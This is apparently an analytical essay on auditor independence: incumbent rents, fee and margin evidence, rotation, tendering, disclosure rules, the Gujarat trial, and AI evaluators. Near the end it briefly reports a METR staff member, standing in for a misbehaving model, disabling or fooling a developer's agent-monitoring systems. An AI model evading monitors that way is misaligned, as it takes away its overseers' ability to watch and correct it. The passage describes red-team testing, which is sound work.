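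Some auditors might offer first-year discounts that others' high fees hide in the average, so Barua and colleagues also checked whether discounted first audits were of lower quality. They counted a first-year fee as discounted if it was lower than their model predicted. The accounts in these audits were no more likely to be corrected later, and the auditors were no less likely to give going-concern warnings or report weak internal controls. Four measures of abnormal accruals also showed no loss of quality.

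This should reassure regulators who feared that cheap audits are careless, but it is weaker evidence about dependence. The method labels about half of all first-year fees as discounted, and many of those clients were probably just easier to audit. Like Reynolds and Francis's study, it also would not detect leniency towards all clients. Barua and colleagues also mention a 2015 study of China by Huang and others that linked discounted first audits to more sanctions and more earnings management, but only where the signing partners changed along with the audit firm. A partner who moves with a client already knows it, so the problem in China may have been unfamiliarity as much as price.

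In the UK, fees did fall after a change of auditor. The median fee was 17 percent lower in the first year, and International Accounting Bulletin reports that fees returned to their old level by the third year. The partial-year error may affect these figures too. Companies also tend to look for a new auditor when they think they are paying too much, so some of the fall may come from their search for a lower fee. *An Information-Based Theory of Auditor Switching* predicts that differences in what auditors know are enough to lower fees for clients that switch.

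Some individual clients saved far more. The Competition Commission (2013) describes one company that changed auditors and got a 30 percent fee cut, fixed for three years, and another that halved its fee through a tender. A third company, which the Commission interviewed, had kept its auditor for over 20 years and held a tender mainly because the auditor wanted to raise its fee by 60 to 70 percent.

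At 10 percent interest, the 30 percent cut was worth 82 percent of the old annual fee. If its old auditor had charged DeAngelo's fee, the company would have gained nothing by switching. The company had probably not compared prices for some time, and its old auditor may have earned more than K + S would normally allow.

### Start-up work and early profits

The most detailed cost data come from the UK inquiry, because audit firms gave the Competition Commission their fees, staff hours and hourly costs. As described earlier, the Commission found that new auditors worked more hours than the firms they replaced. They also used more expensive staff. According to *Evidence on switching costs (and implications for barriers to entry)*, partners, directors and senior managers supplied 14.6 percent of the hours in the old auditor's last year and 19.4 percent in the new auditor's first. Because total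 hours also rose, these senior staff worked about 65 percent more hours under the new auditor.

Profits offer a more convenient way to estimate Q. The difference between the auditor's profit in a later year and in its first year is

(F − A) − (F1 − A − K) = K + (F − F1) = Q.

If learning takes several years, Q is roughly the sum of the early shortfalls in profit, ignoring interest.

The Competition Commission's *Engagement level profitability analysis* gives average margins for FTSE 350 audits between 2006 and 2011. The margin is the share of the fee left after paying for the UK staff who did the work, with partners' time charged at twice the cost of a director's. It averaged about 60.3 percent in years seven to eleven of an auditor's relationship with a client.

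| Year of relationship | Hours compared with the old auditor | Margin over staff cost | Shortfall from 60.3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +24.3% | 52.6% | 7.7 |
| 2 | +31.5% | 50.5% | 9.8 |
| 3 | +14.3% | 56.2% | 4.1 |
| 4 | +8.2% | 58.8% | 1.5 |
| 5 | no data | 59.4% | 0.9 |

If the fee is the same every year, the shortfalls add up to 24 percent of a year's fee. If the fee starts 17 percent lower and recovers by the third year, the total is between 33 and 42 percent, depending on how much of the cut remains in the second year.

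The Commission had not expected margins to fall in the second year and suspected an error in how it had numbered the years. But hours peak in the same year, so the fall may be real, though one loss-making audit accounts for about a percentage point of it. The Commission was also unsure why margins rose, attributing the rise to falling costs in one passage and to both costs and revenue in another. The fee data support the second explanation.

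These margins come from different audits at different stages of the client relationship, and only 50 observations are from the first year. Average margins also varied by 20 percentage points among the six largest audit firms, much more than the 8-point difference between new and old relationships. A few unusual clients or firms could therefore change the estimate a good deal.

An hour of start-up work is also hard to value. It costs the audit firm only the employee's salary if the employee would otherwise have been idle. If the firm could have sold the hour to another client, it loses the whole hourly fee, about two and a half times the salary. Valued at that fee, the extra hours over the four years add up to 78 percent of a year's fee, assuming all of them went into learning about the client.

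The Commission found no sign that auditors consistently cut their first fees to or below direct staff costs. But a fee that covers those costs can still be too low to cover offices, training and a normal profit, so low-balling in DeAngelo's sense remains possible. The Competition Commission's *Profitability* adds that the firms' assurance divisions, which include auditing, were often not their least profitable business. This counts against the idea that audits were loss leaders for consulting.

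Even with this access, the Commission could not establish whether audit profits were above competitive levels. International Accounting Bulletin explains that the Commission had trouble valuing the firms' capital, much of it intangible, and dividing costs between auditing and other services. Estimating Q avoids some of this difficulty, because subtracting early profits from later ones cancels out overheads that stay the same from year to year.

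*Audit Firm Tenure, Non-Audit Services, and Internal Assessments of Audit Quality* (Bell, Causholli and Knechel, 2015) also found lower fees and more effort in first-year audits in the US. But the data are from 2003, and according to IFAC, the international accountants' federation, Arthur Andersen had been the previous auditor in 80 percent of the 120 first-year audits. An auditor taking over from Andersen so soon after Enron probably had more to check than usual.

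### What a change costs the client

*Audit fee residuals* (Doogar, Sivadasan and Solomon, 2015) cites survey evidence that the US Government Accountability Office and the US audit regulator gathered on the costs of changing auditors. Respondents usually put the new auditor's set-up cost above 20 percent of the yearly fee and the client's own cost above about 17 percent, and said that each side usually absorbed its own share. Respondents who feared compulsory changes of auditor had a reason to give high figures.

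Guo, Koch and Zhu (2024), in *Switching Costs and Market Power in Auditing*, inferred switching costs from US companies' choices of auditor. If companies often stay with their auditor when a rival looks like a better choice, researchers using this kind of model conclude that leaving is costly. Forcing every client to change auditors would cost clients between $0.7 billion and $1.2 billion, or 14.2 to 24 percent of their audit fees. The cost was highest for clients moving from a smaller firm to one of the Big Four, the four largest audit firms. If switching costs disappeared, clients would gain at most 5.4 percent of their fees.

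A method like this may count satisfaction with an auditor as a switching cost, because a company that likes its auditor behaves much like one that finds leaving expensive. The low rates of auditor change in the UK are ambiguous for the same reason. The Competition Commission's *Issues statement* (2011) reports that 2.3 percent of FTSE 100 companies and 4 percent of FTSE 250 companies changed auditors in an average year between 2002 and 2010. At those rates, an average relationship would last about 43 years in the FTSE 100 and 25 years in the FTSE 250.

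An S of around 17 percent is consistent with the missing discount if clients keep part of the savings from staying. Suppose K is 20 percent of the fee, S is 17 percent and the fee is flat. Q is then 20 percent of the fee, so the incumbent captures 54 percent of the joint saving, K + S, which is 37 percent of the fee. The incumbent recovers its start-up cost but cannot charge the client for the switching costs it avoids by staying. If this is right, S makes clients reluctant to change auditors without adding much to the rent.

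When Arthur Andersen collapsed in 2002, all its clients had to find new auditors. Many could follow their old audit team to a new firm, while others started with a new team. Blouin, Grein and Rountree (2007), in *An Analysis of Forced Auditor Change*, found that companies with higher switching costs were more likely to follow their old team, while those with greater agency concerns, meaning a greater risk that managers would act against investors' interests, were more likely to choose a different one.

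The first result shows that these costs were large enough to affect choices, but it does not measure their size. It also suggests that much of an audit firm's knowledge of a client is held by the people who did the work. If a partner can take a client to another firm, part of the rent belongs to the partner. The second result is consistent with the idea that investors value an auditor with no history with the company, at least when they have reason to distrust its managers.

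All these estimates of Q assume that rivals bid away their expected profits. Chu, Simunic and colleagues argue that rivals are less likely to do so as a client grows, because fewer local audit offices can take it on efficiently. They therefore measured competition separately for each client instead of treating every audit firm in a city as a possible supplier. Any profit that rivals insist on adds to the incumbent's rent, but comparing the incumbent's early and later profits will not reveal the increase.

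The Competition Commission's margins fit this argument loosely, averaging 61.5 percent on FTSE 100 audits and 58.1 percent on FTSE 250 audits. Differences between industries could easily explain this gap, since margins in the FTSE 350 were 64.6 percent on audits of financial companies and 52.8 percent on audits of industrial companies.

### Fees in long relationships

In the basic model, the fee stays level after the first year. But in 2018, Aloke Ghosh and Subprasiri Siriviriyakul of Baruch College found in US data that Big Four fees rose with the length of the relationship, while reporting delays fell. Smaller audit firms earned no such premium. They concluded, according to CFO's *Should length of tenure for a company's auditor make a difference*, that the large firms earn quasi-rents from long relationships, and that this helps explain why those firms oppose limits on auditors' terms.

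The conclusion depends on whether reporting delay, the number of days from the end of the company's year to the audit report, is a fair measure of the auditor's cost. The two are related. In Doogar and colleagues' fee model, a Big Four audit that took ten days longer cost about 4 percent more. But an auditor can finish sooner by using more staff or by moving work to before the year-end. Barua and colleagues describe how audit firms move work earlier to relieve their busy season, for example by counting stock in June and then checking what came in and went out until December. A client may also get better at preparing its own accounts. Delay could therefore fall while the auditor's hours stayed the same.

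Selection could also explain part of the fee premium. Zhou, Weber and Wen (2024), in *Selection bias in audit firm tenure research*, show that companies that kept their auditors for a long time differed from other companies from the start, in ways that also affect measures of audit quality. The same problem could arise with fees. Companies that find it hard to switch auditors would stay longest and pay most, even if no company's fee rose over time.

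The UK margins level off after about five years, as expected once the auditor has finished learning. Margins averaged 61.6 percent in relationships that began between 1995 and 2000 and 59.2 percent in older ones. These figures are based on actual staff hours, so they are better evidence on cost than reporting delays, but they come from another country and mostly from large clients. The American premium may be real, particularly for companies that rarely hold tenders, but it seems unsafe to treat all of it as rent.

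### Unexplained fees

Researchers have also looked for rents in the fee residual, the part of a company's audit fee that its size, complexity, risk and other characteristics do not predict. Doogar and colleagues describe two studies that found lower-quality accounts at companies with high residuals. Choi and others (2010) concluded that rents had compromised the auditors, while Hribar and others (2014) concluded that auditors had worked harder on bad accounts. Francis, Reynolds's co-author, wrote in 2011 that "we have no idea if fee residuals measure a threat to independence".

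Doogar and colleagues tried to settle whether the residual is cost or rent by looking at what happens to it when the auditor changes. Suppose a company pays 100 more than predicted. If the 100 covers extra work that any auditor would have to do, a new auditor will charge it too. If it is rent, competition will cut the new auditor's first fee by the rent's present value, which might be 500. Even a small share of rent would greatly reduce that fee. If 83 of the 100 were cost and 17 were rent, the new auditor would charge 83 − 5 × 17, or 2 less than predicted.

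In US data from 2001 to 2012, the residual, or the part of the audit fee that a fee model does not explain, persisted almost as strongly when companies switched between Big Four firms as when they kept their auditor. Doogar and colleagues therefore concluded that residuals consist mostly of costs that researchers cannot observe. If so, a high fee relative to similar companies is poor evidence that an auditor depends on its client. This also casts doubt on studies that use high residuals to measure dependence, whatever they find about audit quality.

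Doogar and colleagues' test detects rents that come from S well. If K is zero and S is 20 in the running example, the incumbent charges 1.82 above its yearly cost and a new auditor charges 18.18 below it. But if K is 40 and S is zero, both charge 3.64 above the yearly cost. This extra 3.64 carries over in full, as an ordinary cost would, although the incumbent has 40 at stake. Because they define rent as income above all normal costs, their conclusion is consistent with large quasi-rents that repay start-up work. The test would also miss a rent that raised every client's fee by the same proportion, because the researcher's prediction would already include it.

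### The rent as a share of the yearly fee

The formula Q = K + (F − F1) combines these measurements. The table gives every amount as a percentage of a normal year's fee.

| Evidence | Start-up cost (K) | First-year discount | Value of incumbency (Q) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surveys, with a 15% first-year premium | 20 | −15 | 5 |
| Surveys, with a flat fee | 20 | 0 | 20 |
| UK margins, with a flat fee | 24 | 0 | 24 |
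| UK margins, with the UK fall in fees | included in Q | included in Q | 33–42 |
| Surveys, if the incumbent captures all of K + S | 20 | 17 | 37 |
| UK hours at their full fee, with a flat fee | 78 | 0 | 78 |
| UK hours at their full fee, with the UK fall in fees | 78 | 17–34 | 95–112 |

The evidence is therefore consistent with a rent of anywhere from about 5 percent of a year's fee to slightly more than a full year's fee. For an ordinary listed company, 20 to 40 percent seems most plausible. The lowest estimate depends on the doubtful 15 percent premium. The highest ones assume that every extra hour went into learning and that the firm could have sold all of those hours elsewhere. Weak competition or a client that never compares prices could make the rent larger than the table's estimates. None of these figures includes consulting income.

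Big Four clients in Doogar and colleagues' sample paid an average of about $1.8 million a year. For a client paying that much, a Q of 20 to 40 percent of the annual fee would be $360,000 to $720,000. At 10 percent interest, this is equivalent to a yearly margin of only 1.8 to 3.6 percent of the fee. Under the fee model used in the study, a typical company's actual fee is roughly 58 percent above or 37 percent below the predicted fee, so a rent big enough to matter to an auditor could easily go unnoticed in published fees.

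In the running example, Q is 57 percent of the later fee, which is above the most plausible range. If Q were 30 percent, or about 32, the auditor with twenty other clients would no longer gain by compromising, assuming those clients' rents and everything else stayed the same. It could still gain in a dispute over an estimate, where exposure is unlikely and the penalty is small.

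## Rules that reduce the rent or remove the threat

An auditor gains by compromising when its rent, Q, exceeds d(L + B)/(h − d). A regulator can try to reduce the rent, weaken the dismissal threat, h, or raise the chance of exposure, d, and the losses that follow. Many rules change more than one of these terms, sometimes with opposing effects.

### Forced rotation

Under mandatory rotation, a company must change its audit firm after a set number of years. Dismissal can then cost the auditor only the rent from the years it has left. In the running example, the incumbent earns 5.45 a year above its costs. At 10 percent interest, this rent is worth about 22.7 with five years left and 5.45 with one year left, compared with 60 if there is no limit. When the auditor signs its last opinion for the client, it has no future rent from that client to protect.

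But the yearly rent would probably not stay at 5.45. A limit gives auditors fewer years in which to recover a low first fee. Suppose, as in DeAngelo's model, that competition removes all profit over the auditor's full term of T years and that the client is always indifferent between staying and leaving. The yearly rent is then

F − A = [r(K + S)/(1 + r)] ÷ [1 − 1/(1 + r)^T].

With a ten-year limit this comes to 8.88, so the first fee is 88.88 and the later fee is 108.88.

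| Years of rent left | Value at 5.45 a year | Value at 8.88 a year |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 34.6 | 56.2 |
| 5 | 22.7 | 37.0 |
| 2 | 10.4 | 16.9 |
| 1 | 5.45 | 8.88 |

At the start of year two, when nine years remain, the limit reduces the rent only from 60 to 56.2. It protects independence mainly towards the end of the term. K and S also recur every ten years. Counting from a change of auditor today, the present value of these costs rises from 60 to 97.6, and the client pays for the increase through higher fees.

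Rotation also weakens the auditor's bond, because the auditor will lose its other clients too. If twenty other clients each have five years left, B falls from 120 to 74 and the threshold falls from 57.8 to 52.7. An auditor with nine years left with this client would still gain slightly by compromising, but one with eight years left would not.

The limit also makes it cheaper for the client to carry out a threat to leave. A client whose auditor has two years left must soon bear the cost of a change anyway, so the two sides jointly save only 16.9 by staying together. With an equal split, leaving early costs the client 8.5, compared with 30 when there is no limit. Cheynel and Zhou (2024), in *Auditor Tenure and Misreporting*, found a similar effect when they estimated a model of competition between audit firms. In their model, rotation makes an incumbent less worth keeping, so many more companies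 change auditors even before the limit forces them to.

Rotation may help more by raising the chance of exposure than by reducing the rent. A new audit firm has less reason to defend its predecessor's judgements. Florio (2024), in *A structured literature review of empirical research on mandatory auditor rotation*, describes the argument that a departing auditor works harder in its last year because it knows its successor will examine the work. If the prospect of a successor doubled d from 5 to 10 percent, the threshold in the example would rise from 52.7 to 118.5, and no auditor in the table would gain by compromising.

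### What rotation would cost clients

The best-known estimate of this cost comes from Gerakos and Syverson (2013), in *Competition in the Audit Market*. They studied how US public companies chose their auditors between 2008 and 2010, when about 95 percent kept the same one from year to year. In their model, the value to company i of hiring auditor j is

U = δ_j − α ln(p_ij) + βx_ij + ε_ij.

Here δ is the auditor's general appeal, p is its fee, and α measures how much clients care about fees. x covers known features of the match, including whether the auditor did last year's audit, and ε covers anything else that makes the auditor suit the company. Companies publish only the fee they paid, so Gerakos and Syverson used the fees of similar clients to predict what the other auditors would have charged. They then simulated rotation by removing the current auditor from the choices of every company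 that had reached the limit. They measured the cost to each company as the fee cut it would need to be as well off as before.

In the published version of the paper, Gerakos and Syverson estimate the total loss at about $2.7 billion for a ten-year limit and $4.7 billion to $5.0 billion for a four-year limit. These losses equal about 25 percent and 43 to 45 percent of the $11 billion in audit fees that public companies paid in 2010. Fees could also rise by $0.75 billion to $1.3 billion a year, because the remaining auditors would no longer compete with the incumbent.

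Their estimates also show that fees have little effect on a company's decision to keep its auditor. A 1 percent rise in an auditor's fee lowered the average company's chance of choosing that auditor by about 1.5 to 1.7 percent, but by only 0.05 to 0.1 percent if it was the company's current auditor. Having a current relationship mattered a great deal and its length much less, which fits one-off costs like K and S better than an attachment that keeps growing.

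The total is for the first year of the rule, when every auditor relationship over the limit would end at once. In later years, under a ten-year limit, perhaps a tenth of companies would have to change auditors each year, so the yearly total would fall if the loss comes only from switching. But the loss could continue for years if a company has to give up an auditor that suited it unusually well.

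Guo, Koch and Zhu, described in the previous section, put the loss from forcing every client to change auditors at only $0.7 billion to $1.2 billion. The two studies' estimates for the same market differ severalfold, so neither deserves much confidence. Gerakos and Syverson also did not try to measure the benefits of rotation. They acknowledge that managers might pay to keep an auditor because it is lenient, in which case some of the "loss" would be a gain for investors. They reject this interpretation because earlier research had not found that long relationships made auditors less independent.

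### Long relationships and audit quality

That research mostly measures audit quality, which depends on discovery as well as independence. Suppose that over ten years an auditor's chance of discovering an error rises from 70 to 85 percent, while its chance of reporting an error it has discovered falls from 95 to 85 percent. Audit quality, the product of the two, rises from 0.67 to 0.72 even though the auditor has become less independent. A finding that quality improves with time therefore does not refute DeAngelo.

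Several studies that Gerakos and Syverson cite found more audit failures in the early years of an auditor's relationship with a client, and others found that quality increased with the relationship's length. But CPA Practice Advisor (2018) describes a study that found support for US regulators' concern that a long relationship may harm audit quality. Both patterns could be real. A new auditor may miss errors while still learning about the client, and a long-serving auditor may be slow to correct an error it has approved several times. The second problem could arise even if the auditor earned no rent.

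Most of these studies compare companies that chose how long to keep their auditors, so they also have the selection problem that Zhou, Weber and Wen identified. Countries that forced companies to rotate auditors offer a more direct test. Spain once required rotation, and a 2009 study by Ruiz-Barbadillo and colleagues found no evidence that the rule made auditors there more likely to give going-concern warnings, according to *Audit Retendering and Mandatory Auditor Rotation*.

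Florio reviewed 128 empirical studies of mandatory rotation published between 2000 and 2022. Favourable and unfavourable results were roughly balanced until 2015, and favourable ones have been slightly more common since. The results depended on the country, the research method and whether the firm or only the partner had to change. Few of the studies examined independence itself. Because this count gives weak and strong studies the same weight, the recent shift is only mild support for rotation. In Cheynel and Zhou's model, by contrast, rotation leads to more misstatements, both because audit firms reduce quality and because more companies have new auditors.

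A milder rule requires the partner in charge to rotate off but lets the audit firm stay. The firm keeps its whole rent, but the partner has less to lose. In the earlier example, a partner who received 10 percent of a client's rent of 60 preferred honesty only if the personal penalty was at least about $41,000. A partner who must leave after five more years has a stake of 2.3 instead of 6, so a penalty of about $7,700 is enough.

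The evidence on changing partners is thin but somewhat reassuring. CPA Practice Advisor (2020) reports that Gipper and colleagues found little sign of auditor capture or complacency at the average client of the six largest US firms, and only limited benefits from a fresh look. Gipper suggested easing the change by having the new partner shadow the old one. That protects the firm's knowledge, but it probably also passes on the old partner's assumptions. However, *Costs of mandatory periodic audit partner rotation* found significantly higher fees and later audit reports just after a change of partner, which suggests that part of K belongs to the partner rather than the firm.

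### Rotation rules in Europe and the United States

Italy has required companies to rotate audit firms since 1975. Spain, Greece and the Czech Republic each tried the rule and dropped it, as Florio recounts. After the 2007–2009 financial crisis, the European Union adopted mandatory rotation for listed companies, banks and insurers, effective June 2016.

The European Union sets a basic limit of ten years on how long a firm can audit the same company. Member states may extend it to 20 years if the company holds a public tender after the first ten, or to 24 if it then hires two audit firms that sign a joint report. A regulator can grant up to two more years in exceptional cases. The departing firm cannot audit the company again for four years. The partners in charge of the audit must leave it after seven years and cannot return for three.

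With the 20-year extension, the limit barely changes the rent early in the relationship. Under the same assumptions, the yearly rent is 6.41, and an auditor at the start of year two has about 59 at stake.

US rules limit how long a partner can serve on a client's audit, but not how long the audit firm can. The profession introduced a seven-year limit for partners in 1978, and the Sarbanes-Oxley Act reduced it to five in 2002. The Government Accountability Office considered requiring companies to change audit firms in 2003 and advised waiting to see how the other reforms worked. In 2011, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which regulates US auditors, asked for comments on the idea, and most of the 684 letters it received were opposed. The House of Representatives passed a bill in 2013 to forbid such a rule, and the PCAOB's chairman said in 2014 that the board had no active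 project on term limits.

A revival seems unlikely soon. Umesh (2026), in *SEC audit rule rollback puts $400m in accounting fees at risk*, reported in September that the SEC was planning to ease post-Enron audit rules.

### Appointments the client cannot cancel

Rotation still allows the client to dismiss its auditor before the limit. *Audit Regulations, Audit Market Structure, and Financial Reporting Quality* (Bleibtreu and Stefani, 2021) lists fixed appointments of several years among the rules meant to protect independence, since the auditor cannot lose the client during the term.

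If the appointment lasts five years and the client can then renew it, the rent remains, but an honest report no longer puts it at immediate risk. At renewal, keeping the incumbent again saves the two sides K + S, so under DeAngelo's assumptions the auditor has 60 at stake. A client that holds a grudge over an honest report in year one can take that 60 away four years later, a loss worth 41 in year one. It seems unlikely that h would stay high for that long, because the dispute may no longer matter and the managers may have moved on. The last report before renewal has little such delay, because the auditor signs it just before the client decides.

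A fixed appointment that the client can neither cancel nor renew would set h to zero throughout. This would cost as much as rotation, because a new auditor would have to start again at the end of each term. The experiment by Dopuch, King and Schwartz, described earlier, included a rule of this kind, which made auditors less willing to give biased reports.

The threat of dismissal also has a legitimate use in disciplining careless auditors. A company barred from dismissing its auditor would be stuck with one it found to be incompetent in the first year. Managers could still punish an honest auditor by buying less consulting from it. EU law requires a first appointment of at least one year and lets member states set a longer minimum, but one year gives an auditor hardly any protection.

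### Compulsory tendering

Under a tendering rule, the company must invite bids from time to time but may reappoint its auditor. Since 2015, companies in the UK's FTSE 350 have had to hold a tender at least every ten years. In 2010, China required its state-owned financial companies to hold a tender every three years and to change audit firms after five.

A compulsory tender can reduce the rent because the company bears part of the switching costs, S, whether or not it changes auditors. If running the tender accounts for 10 of the 20 in switching costs, changing auditors costs the client only another 10 once the tender is under way, so the incumbent's rent falls from 60 to 50. But a tender also gives a dissatisfied client a convenient time to leave. If it raised h from 50 to 65 percent, an honest auditor's expected loss would increase from 30 to 32.5, despite the smaller rent. Hatfield, Agoglia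 and Sanchez's experiment, described earlier, suggests that a tender can make auditors more reluctant to challenge a client.

*Audit Retendering and Mandatory Auditor Rotation* compares tendering with forced rotation, using the bidding model described in an earlier section. With the numbers used there, the client expects to pay 11.25 more under tendering, which is the incumbent's average gain from knowing whether the client is hard to audit.

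In return, the client sometimes keeps an auditor that is better at finding problems. In the model, a company raises money for a project and the auditor tries to detect whether the project is bad. An incumbent can audit a hard client more cheaply than a newcomer, so it chooses to do more work. Suppose it detects 40 percent of bad projects at hard clients, while a newcomer detects 30 percent, and one project in five is bad. One client in four is hard, and the incumbent wins the tender at a hard client 25 percent of the time. Tendering therefore prevents an extra loss of

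0.25 × 0.25 × 0.20 × (0.40 − 0.30) = 0.125 percent

of the money invested. This equals the extra fee of 11.25 when the company is raising 9,000, or $9 million. A company raising more than that would do better with tendering, and one raising less would do better with rotation. A regulator that cared equally about clients and auditors would always prefer tendering in this model, since the extra fee only moves money from one to the other.

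The paper adds that an auditor with no chance of reappointment has no reason to spend money learning things that will help only with later audits. Auditors who expect the later rent may also compete it away in their first bids, which would reduce the cost to the client. But the model assumes that the client takes the lowest bid and does not care which opinion it gets. The model is therefore much better evidence about fees and audit quality than about independence.

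Real tenders leave more room for judgement. EU law makes the board's audit committee responsible for the process and requires it to evaluate bids against criteria set in advance. The company must be able to show the regulator that the process was fair. These requirements make it harder to choose an auditor for its leniency, but the company may still negotiate directly with bidders, so managers can find out the bidders' views. At a 2019 meeting, members of European audit committees discussed tenders that took more of their time and involved management more heavily than an ordinary review of the auditor, according to Tapestry Networks' *the audit tender process*. Management's greater involvement is a drawback if the tender is meant to weaken its influence.

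### Handing over what the old auditor knows

A new auditor's start-up cost falls if the old auditor has to share what it knows. When a company changes auditors, EU law requires the old auditor to give the new one its detailed reports to the audit committee from earlier years and any information it sent to regulators.

If a handover saved a new auditor 15 of its start-up cost of 40, the rent would fall from 60 to 45. The rents from other clients would also fall, which would shrink the bond. For the auditor with twenty other clients, the threshold would be 54.4, so it would now do better by being honest. The client's later fee would fall from 105.45 to 104.09. A handover therefore avoids the main drawback of rotation, which reduces the rent only by making people repeat work.

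It does make leaving easier for the client. With an equal split, a client that leaves loses 22.5 instead of 30, so its threats to leave become credible in smaller disputes. A handover might offset this by raising the chance of exposure, since the successor can see which problems the old auditor raised and then dropped.

The saving may be small in practice. Many Arthur Andersen clients followed their old audit teams, which suggests that much of an auditor's knowledge is in people's heads. An auditor that expects to hand over its reports may also write less in them. The new firm receives the reports only after winning the client, so it cannot use them to decide what to bid. EU law separately requires the company's tender documents to explain its business. If bidders could learn from such documents which clients were hard, the incumbent's information rent of 11.25 would disappear as well.

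### Making dismissals public

Disclosure can make a threat to dismiss the auditor less credible by making it more costly to carry out. The software company in the earlier example would gain 34.87 by finding an auditor that agreed with it. With an equal split, leaving costs the company 30, so its threat is credible. Suppose it must now explain publicly why it dismissed its auditor, and a dismissal after a dispute costs it another 10 in lost investor confidence. Leaving then costs 40, which is more than the company would gain, so it stays.

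If investors instead distrust every change of auditor, including one made to save money, the extra 10 works like a switching cost, and the incumbent can use it to negotiate a higher fee. The auditor and client jointly save 70 by staying together, so with an equal split each loses 35 if they part. That loss is just enough to stop the software company from leaving, but the auditor now has more to lose in any dispute where the client would gain more than 35. Disclosure therefore works best if outsiders can tell a dispute over the accounts from a dispute over the fee.

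US companies must disclose disputes with a departing auditor to investors, whereas EU law requires companies to report an auditor's dismissal or resignation, and the reasons for it, to the national regulator. Companies may be more candid with a regulator, which can investigate further, but investors do not learn enough from such a report to punish the company. The EU rule also applies only when an auditor leaves during an engagement, so a company that waits until the term ends to replace its auditor may not have to explain why.

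### Choosing and paying the auditor centrally

The most complete solution is to stop the client from choosing or paying its auditor. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan tested this in a randomised trial with environmental auditors in Gujarat, India, and published the main results in 2013.

Since 1996, Gujarat had required plants with a high potential to pollute to hire an outside auditor each year. Auditors measured a plant's air and water pollution three times a year and reported to the state regulator, the Gujarat Pollution Control Board. The board could fine plants, close them or cut off their water and electricity, and it often did so when it had clear evidence of a violation. But by 2009, the board, the plants and the auditors themselves agreed that the reports were unreliable. J-PAL's *Gujarat adopts reforms after impact study shows they reduce pollution*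 explains that plants, especially the dirtiest ones, were unlikely to hire an auditor that told the truth. (J-PAL is a research network that runs trials of this kind.)

The trial covered 473 plants in Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities. J-PAL's *Improving Third-Party Audits and Regulatory Compliance in India* reports that the researchers randomly assigned 233 plants to a new system and left the other 240 in the old one.

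| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of auditor | The plant chose | Random assignment |
| Payment | The plant paid a negotiated fee, about 24,000 rupees on average | A common pool paid a fixed 45,000 rupees |
| Checks on accuracy | None | Engineering colleges repeated a random 20 percent of readings |
| Reward for accuracy | None | Bonus for accurate reports in the second year |

To check the auditors' accuracy, the researchers sent independent teams to repeat some of the measurements soon afterwards, using the same methods. They also had every plant measured independently one year after the new system began. They could therefore compare the auditors' reports with something close to the truth, which is rarely possible in financial auditing.

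Under the old system, 29 percent of audit reports falsely showed pollution below the legal limit. The gap between reported and actual pollution was widest for particulate matter, the fine dust in smoke. Auditors reported that 7 percent of plants exceeded the limit, when 59 percent did. They reported nearly three-quarters of plants as just under the limit, but independent measurements found only 19 percent in that range. The average fee was well below the 40,000 rupees that a full audit cost, so many auditors probably skipped some of the tests.

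Auditors in the new system were 23 percentage points less likely to report falsely that a plant met the limit, a reduction of about 80 percent. Their readings still clustered a little below the limit, so some false reporting continued. Some auditors worked under both systems at the same time and reported more accurately under the new one, so the improvement came from the auditors' incentives and not from replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones.

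The plants responded by cutting emissions by 0.21 standard deviations on average, or 28 percent according to J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*. The dirtiest plants made the largest cuts, probably because the board reserved its harshest penalties for them. In 2015 Gujarat began assigning auditors at random across the state, using software that gives neither the auditors nor the regulator any say in who audits a plant.

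This is the strongest evidence available that clients' control over auditors can corrupt their reports, and that changing the system can largely correct them. But it cannot show how much of the problem came from the rent, because no group of plants received only random assignment. In the model's terms, random assignment brought h close to zero, the repeat measurements raised d, and the bonus added a reward for honesty. The higher fee also meant auditors could afford to do the work properly. The researchers compared reports from before and after the bonus began, and from auditors who had faced more or fewer checks, and found that bonuses and checks each seemed to improve accuracy. If they did, the changes to assignment and payment do not explain all of the improvement.

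Incumbency may have mattered little in Gujarat. Measuring smoke with a standard procedure takes less knowledge of the client than auditing a multinational's accounts, so K was probably small. Auditors who accepted 24,000 rupees for a job that should have cost 40,000 also do not appear to have been collecting large rents. They may instead have been selling cheap reports to plants that wanted them. If so, the trial supports DeAngelo's broader point that a client's power to choose its auditor threatens independence, but not her explanation of why the auditor depends on the client.

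A small K also makes random assignment cheap. In the running example, assigning a new auditor every year would mean paying 140 for each audit instead of 105.45, before counting the client's own time. Longer assignments would reduce this cost, and the client would still have no threat to make if it could not end them. Pollution is also easier to check than accounts, because a second team can repeat a measurement but not a judgement about whether a customer will pay its debts. J-PAL thinks adapted versions of the reform would produce similar results in other fields. That seems most plausible where someone can check the auditor's findings cheaply. *Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) recommends independent selection and payment for auditors of algorithms, and its success may depend on the same condition.

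## The size of an incumbent AI evaluator's advantage

Most of what a financial auditor learns about a client stays useful from one year to the next. An AI evaluator (an outside organisation that tests and reports on an AI developer's models or safety practices) may have to repeat much of its preparation for each new model. If so, a rival can catch up each time, and the incumbent would lose less if the developer replaced it.

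### What an evaluator has to set up

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) note in *Frontier AI Auditing* that developers usually give evaluators access to confidential information through bespoke contracts, and that standards for such work are only beginning to emerge. The two sides also have to make practical arrangements. According to *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, OpenAI has protocols for setting the scope of the work, providing a secure environment at its offices, talking to employees and disclosing conflicts of interest. An evaluator that moved to another developer would have to negotiate most of this again, but could reuse some of it for the same developer's next model.

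The evaluator also has to learn how the developer works. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, used internal documents, written answers and interviews with key employees when it reviewed a 2025 risk report by Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. In early 2026, a METR employee spent three weeks testing some of Anthropic's systems for monitoring its AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks on a computer with little supervision. METR reports that the employee found several new vulnerabilities. The employee, acting in place of a misbehaving model, could disable or fool the monitors with modest effort, according to METR's *Progress Report* (2026). A developer can use the same monitoring system for many models, so most of this knowledge would help with the next assessment, at least until Anthropic fixed the weaknesses.

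An evaluator can use many of its tests and testing tools for every developer. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR followed the same process at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI within one month. It judged the models' abilities partly from six benchmarks, or standard sets of tasks, and eight open-ended challenges. An evaluator's spending on its own security also protects the information of all the developers it works with. METR (2026) increased its investment in security after attackers stole one of its access keys in March 2026 and probed its systems in May.

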